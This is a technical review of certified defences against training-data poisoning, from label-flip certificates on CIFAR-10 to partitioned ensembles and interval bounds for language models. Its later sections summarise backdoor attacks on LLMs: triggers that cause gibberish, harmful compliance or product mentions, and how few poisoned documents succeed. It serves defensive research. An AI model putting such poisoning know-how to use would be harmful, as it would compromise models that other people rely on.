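ScaLabelCert gives exact answers only for infinitely wide networks, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried AGT, which works for networks of ordinary size. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues had described AGT as complementary to voting methods and suggested combining the two.

In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, AGT certified a single linear layer trained for two epochs on the pretrained features, and ScaLabelCert certified an infinitely wide network on the same features. ScaLabelCert had higher certified accuracy than AGT at every clipping threshold tested for AGT. The comparison is reasonably fair even though the models differed, because the wide network had no non-linear activation and so could also compute only a linear function of the features. Much of the gap probably exists because AGT's intervals are loose.

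AGT did better as a component of EnsembleCert. To find out how many flips a base model withstands, the researchers ran AGT with a budget of one flip, then two, and so on until it could no longer certify the prediction. AGT does not determine which class the model would switch to, so they used the same number for every class. This is safe because reaching a particular class takes at least as many flips as leaving the current one.

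The resulting certificates were substantially better than SS-DPA's for the same ensembles of linear models. So even loose intervals can prove that a base model withstands more than one flip, and each additional flip it withstands is one more that an attacker needs to change its vote. However, the trial covered only CIFAR-10 and small numbers of parts, because repeating AGT for every budget took so much computation. SS-DPA is easy to beat with so few models, and the trial does not show that a few models analysed with AGT can match the certificates that SS-DPA gets from 1,000.

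An ensemble also does not remove the causes of AGT's loose bounds, and each false label makes up a larger share of the data in a smaller partition. The combination seems most promising for shallow models that learn quickly from good features, which is the case the researchers tested.

### Beyond false labels and infinite width

All of these experiments assume, as SS-DPA does, that the attacker can flip labels but cannot alter images. Plain DPA also covers inserted examples, whose effect on a model is much harder to analyse. In ScaLabelCert's weighted vote, the similarity between an example and the test input limits how much damage a false label on that example can do. An attacker who can insert an example with arbitrary features might make that similarity very large, unless the defender limits the features' size. One insertion could then outweigh all the clean labels, and analysing the model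 would give no better bound than DPA's worst-case assumption. The argument for many partitions therefore still holds against this attacker.

Small changes to features lie between these cases. EnsembleCert could handle them if the defender knew how many altered examples each base model withstands. QPCert, from *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024), certifies wide networks against altered features and backdoors. It uses the same kernel approach but again relies on a mixed-integer program that grows with the number of labelled examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe efficient certificates of this kind as an open challenge. A defender who wants to train fewer models against general attacks can use the run-off. Rezaei and colleagues report that it often beat the previous best certificates with 32 times less computing power.

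The assumption of infinite width is also a problem when certifying an actual network. If the narrowest layer has $w$ neurons, the network's output differs from that of the kernel model by at most a constant times $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. The ratio $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$ is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of one million, and the constant depends on the network. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues point out that kernel certificates are exact only in the infinite limit and may be incomplete for real networks. A finite network could also change its answer if the worst attack leaves the kernel model's score barely on the correct side of zero.

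A defender can avoid this problem by deploying the SVM or the kernel regression model instead of the network it approximates. The label-flip certificate then applies to the deployed model without approximation. Unlike AGT's certificates, it also does not depend on the random seed, because the kernel averages over all initial weights. On CIFAR-10, this model would be a linear classifier on pretrained features. It is unknown whether a deep network of ordinary size also withstands more false labels than an ensemble of such networks, because no existing method can certify a network of that size tightly enough to make the comparison.

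## Whether either method reaches backdoors in large language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on smaller datasets of instructions, sample answers and human preferences. An attacker can poison either stage. The trigger might be a phrase in the prompt that makes the model write nonsense or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

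### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of pretraining attacks assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, that would be an unrealistic amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice as much text. In total they trained 72 models, using three random seeds for each setting.

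Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of the model's text with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

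The increase exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training the largest model on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest did not protect it.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the researchers resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

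The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple, with low-stakes effects, and a more complex behaviour might take more documents to teach. This attack failed with 100 documents, but a better one might succeed with that many.

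### Five hundred models for one answer

DPA's certified radius is half of the winner's lead, so a certificate against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 500 votes. Even if every model agrees, the defender needs 500 models trained on separate parts of the data. With 260 billion tokens, each part has 0.52 billion. The defender could train 500 full-size models or, following Wang and Feizi's approach to narrower networks, shrink each model in proportion to its data:

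| | One model | 500 full-size models | 500 small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per model | 260 billion | 0.52 billion | 0.52 billion |
| Parameters per model | 13 billion | 13 billion | 26 million |
| Parameters to store | 13 billion | 6.5 trillion | 13 billion |
| Training computation | 1× | about 1× | about 1/500× |
| Computation per query | 1× | 500× | about 1× in theory |

The small models would take little compute, but each would have less than a twentieth of the parameters of the smallest model in the poisoning study. The full-size models would take 500 times as much compute to run, and each would have learned from only half a billion tokens. Voting probably would not restore knowledge that none of the models had enough text to learn.

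Assuming a unanimous vote is also optimistic. If 70% of the models voted for the leading answer and 10% for the runner-up, the defender would need 834 models, each trained on about 0.31 billion tokens. Since DPA counts each edited document as two changes, protecting against 250 edited web pages would take at least 1,000 models, even with a unanimous vote.

More data would help, because a developer with 15 trillion tokens could give each of 500 models 30 billion, more than the 12 billion that the study's 600-million-parameter model normally trained on. But Souly and colleagues point out that a larger collection also gives attackers more places to insert text. They cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. Manipulation on that scale would far exceed what any certificate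 from 500 models could cover.

A much smaller ensemble might work in practice against the attack in the study. The defender could split the 260 billion tokens into ten parts and train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each. Each model would train on about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, and in the study even 100 were too few. The attacker would need about 1,500 documents, directed to those models' parts of the data, to plant the backdoor in six of the ten models. The certificate for ten models covers at most five insertions, so nearly all of this protection would rest on experiments with one kind of attack.

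### From class labels to free text

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but two language models can give the same advice in different words. If 500 models each write a paragraph and the defender counts identical paragraphs, each paragraph may get only one vote. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, put the vocabulary of a typical model at about 50,000 tokens, so there are about $50{,}000^{100}$ possible 100-token answers.

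Voting on each token separately keeps the number of options manageable, but each certificate then depends on the earlier tokens. A proof that poison cannot change the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged. If the attacker changes the second token, the models predict every later token from different text, and the proof for the tenth no longer applies.

Ghitu and Wicker handle this by having all the models vote on each token and adding the winner to the prompt before the next vote. The certified radius of the text is the smallest radius among its tokens, so if the first three tokens have radii of 40, 12 and 30, the three-token text has a radius of 12. With at most 12 changes, an attacker cannot alter the first token, so the models vote on the second token with the same prompt as they would without the attack. The second token is therefore also unchanged, and the same reasoning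 applies to the third.

Long answers are difficult to certify this way because the radius of the whole text is the smallest radius of any of its tokens. If each token had a 95% chance of a sufficient certificate, independently of the others, only 0.6% of 100-token texts would have one for every token. Many words would also be reasonable at most points in a text. A vote split between "begin" and "start" may give a radius of zero even though the choice does not matter.

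The guarantee that no token can change is called stability. Ghitu and Wicker also define validity, which guarantees only that the attacker cannot force a particular harmful output. Suppose 500 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request:

- "Sorry" gets 300 votes.
- "I" gets 150.
- "Sure", the word the attacker wants, gets 10.
- Other words share the remaining 40.

If "Sorry" wins ties, 75 changes are not enough for "I" to replace it. To make "Sure" win, the attacker must move 146 votes to it from "Sorry", giving "Sure" 156 votes and "Sorry" 154. The answer is therefore stable against 75 changes and valid against 145.

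Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates this second number. It moves votes to the target from the leading token until that token is level with the next one, then from both together, until the target is ahead. The published formula, however, returns the target's final vote count, which is 155 in this example. If the target already had some votes, this count is larger than the number the attacker had to move. The error is small when the models almost all agree, but if the experiments used this formula, some of the radii for split votes may be too large.

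An attacker must win the vote on every token to force a whole phrase, so a certificate for any one token is enough to block the phrase. Ghitu and Wicker use the weakest token instead of the strongest, which is safe but conservative. Deciding what to block is a more serious problem. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" does not cover "combine ammonia and bleach", and nobody can list every wording of every dangerous instruction. Validity is much more useful when the harmful outputs form a short list, such as the wrong payment account or an unauthorised command.

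The models can also vote on short phrases, which takes fewer rounds. In tests with five-token phrases, certificates were stronger for later phrases than for earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models' answers had often converged on the same standard refusal. The high radius for later phrases reflects agreement on boilerplate and is little evidence of how well the method would certify varied text.

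They leave backdoor triggers as an open problem. As with DPA on images, a token certificate computed on a triggered prompt rules out any effect of poison within the radius but does not show that the trigger itself is harmless.

### Bounding a pretraining run

Parameter intervals would avoid the need to train an ensemble, but the published experiments are much smaller than pretraining. The household power run took about 200 steps on a network with 50 hidden neurons, and the part of PilotNet that AGT bounded had layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Pythia's pretraining updates 6.9 billion weights per step and takes about 142,000 steps, judging from the halfway checkpoint that Souly and colleagues used.

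In the one-weight example earlier, the AGT interval grew by a factor of about 1.5 per step. Smaller training steps reduce this factor, but the growth compounds:

| Growth per step | After 20 steps | After 200 steps | After 142,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,325× | about $10^{35}$× | about $10^{25{,}005}$× |
| 2% | 1.5× | 52× | about $10^{1{,}221}$× |
| 0.01% | 1.002× | 1.02× | about 1.5 million× |

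These rates are illustrative, and growth in a real run would vary from step to step. Average growth would have to stay below about 0.0016% per step to keep the total below tenfold over 142,000 steps. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that AGT's bounds become vacuous within a few training iterations, especially when there are many classes.

A language model also contains operations that interval arithmetic handles badly. Attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on information from others, multiplies pairs of uncertain quantities and converts the results into proportions. Interval arithmetic does not enforce the constraint that these proportions add up to one, so its bounds may allow every earlier token to receive nearly all the attention at once. Normalisation divides a layer's values by a measure of their spread, and if the interval for that spread comes close to zero, the interval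 for the result can be enormous.

The output creates a further difficulty because language models train with cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary, so the uncertainty in about 50,000 scores enters every gradient. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues found that straight-line bounds on softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, can be orders of magnitude looser than assuming that each probability lies between 0 and 1. To certify a token after training, AGT's final check would have to show that the winning token scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

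AGT's tighter analysis of small changes to features has no obvious counterpart in text, because replacing one word with another can change the numerical representation completely. A defender who wants to cover arbitrary documents would need the version with gradient clipping. The computation needed for the bounds is another obstacle. For CROWN, the tighter of AGT's two methods in deep networks, it grows with the cube of the network's width, compared with the square for ordinary training. Making a network ten times wider would multiply the computation for certification by 1,000 and for training by 100.

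If 250 poisoned documents land at random in 142,000 batches, a budget of two per batch would almost certainly cover them, because the chance that any batch gets three or more is about one in 8,000. But AGT would then have to allow for two poisoned documents in every batch, or 284,000 in total, which would make the bound much looser.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues extend AGT to polyhedra, shapes that can represent how one weight depends on another. This could reduce the growth, but tracking the relationships among billions of weights would take far more computation than giving each weight its own interval. Nobody appears to have published a certificate of this kind for pretraining a language model.

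### Partitioning the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining and starts from a model already trained on language, so each part of the partitioned data can be small. Ghitu and Wicker used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. A rank-8 correction to a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix has 32,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

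One experiment fine-tuned OLMo-2, a model with one billion parameters, to call software tools such as those an assistant might use to transfer money. The dataset of 50,000 examples covered 150 tools and was divided into 500 parts of 100 examples, with a separate LoRA adapter trained on each part. The certificate guarantees validity and counts every other valid tool call as harmful.

| | Correct tool chosen | Median certified radius | Time per query on one graphics processor |
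|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40% | none | 0.3 seconds |
| 500 adapters, all layers | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |
| 500 adapters, last three layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |

The largest possible radius for 500 models is 250, so the models trained on all layers must have been nearly unanimous on at least half of the test cases. Their shared starting point probably explains why 100 examples each were enough. The radius applies to the ensemble's call whether or not it is correct, and a third of the calls were wrong. Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much partitioning lowers accuracy.

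A radius of 249 means 249 insertions or deletions, or 124 rewritten examples under the paper's definition. That is only 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, but it could be enough to stop a realistic attack. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues (2023) in which as few as 100 poisoned instruction examples gave chosen words and phrases a negative slant in the language model T5. That attack had a different target and model, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

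Training all 500 adapters took less than two hours on one processor. The delay at query time is harder to remove. Running the models in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds, but with 500 times the computation of a single model. Adapting only the last three of the model's 16 layers lets the ensemble run the first 13 once for all the adapters. It evaluates $13 + 500 \times 3 = 1{,}513$ layers instead of 8,000, which is consistent with the measured speed-up of nearly six times.

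### Preference data

A second experiment covered preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. Ghitu and Wicker split a public Anthropic dataset of such pairs into 20 parts. They trained 20 copies of each of three models, which had one to four billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a model to favour the preferred answers. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

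| Guarantee | Against 1 change | Against 5 changes | Against 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change, plain vote | 86–95% of prompts | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| First token cannot change, with run-off | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Opening tokens that cannot change, plain vote | 5.8–6.3 on average | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Opening tokens that cannot change, with run-off | 8.0–8.3 on average | 3.2–4.5 | 0.8–1.3 |
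| First token cannot become the harmful one | 100% of prompts | 96–99% | 26–55% |

The run-off helped far more here than on images, probably because the models split their first votes among many similar tokens and the second round brought those votes back together. Even with the run-off, only about eight tokens at the start of an answer were guaranteed to stay the same after a single change to the data, which is of little use to someone who needs a reliable paragraph. Protecting the first token is still useful, because an attack that changes an initial "Sorry" to "Sure" can lead the model to comply with the request.

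Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning is more secure than preference training, but their evidence is weak. The tool-calling ensemble had 500 models, while the preference ensembles had 20, which limits their radius to 10 whatever the training method. The tasks also differed.

The reported validity is much higher, above 90% against nine changes, for a collective certificate that assumes the attacker must keep up the harmful output over several prompts. This figure should be treated with caution because the published optimisation program reverses the proof's condition for which models the attacker can exploit, and it is unclear which version the experiments used.

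They also attacked the ensembles directly, poisoning about 10% of the preference pairs so that the models would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" Voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.73% for the one-billion-parameter model with Tesla as the subject, and reduced it for all three models and all four subjects tested. This attack is far larger than the certificates cover. As in Wang and Feizi's image tests, each model in the ensemble may have seen too few poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. Each also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model.

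### Trusting the pretrained model

All 500 adapters in the tool-calling experiment modify the same pretrained model. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in that model, every adapter could inherit it. On a prompt with the trigger, the ensemble might then vote unanimously for the attacker's answer and certify it with the largest possible radius. The certificate would be true, since no small change to the fine-tuning data could alter the answer, but it would offer no protection against the backdoor in the pretrained model.

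The poisoning study by Souly and colleagues gives this concern empirical support, but it does not establish how often such a backdoor would survive fine-tuning. It cites earlier evidence that gibberish backdoors persist through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It also cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors are more likely to persist in larger models, though they did not plant theirs during pretraining.

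Using a frozen language model only to produce features makes both families of certificates practical, but it requires the defender to trust pretraining even more. To detect fraud, a company might run each incoming message through the model once and train a small classifier on the resulting list of numbers. An ensemble of 500 such classifiers could share that one pass, as in SS-DPA. If the features come from a model trained on other data, the defender can also partition the labelled messages themselves and certify against inserted ones.

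AGT would have to bound only the small classifier. With two classes, large batches and a short run, the conditions would be close to those under which AGT gave useful bounds for retinal scans. The exact label-flip methods also apply, since they already work with pretrained features. Adapters spread through the whole model are harder to bound. They have few weights, but a change in an early layer still passes through attention and normalisation in every later layer. Nobody appears to have published a parameter-interval certificate for fine-tuning a language model, even for the last layer.

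Some certificates for text classifiers also deal with triggers directly. TextGuard, by Pei and colleagues (2023), splits the data and takes a majority vote. According to Ghitu and Wicker, it provides guarantees against backdoors whose triggers are words. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, use random changes to the text and note that certified defences against backdoors in language models are still lacking. Xiang and colleagues (2024) cover models that look up documents before they answer. Their method processes each document separately and combines the results, so that a few corrupted documents cannot determine the output. This protects against false material supplied at query time but not against poisoned training data.
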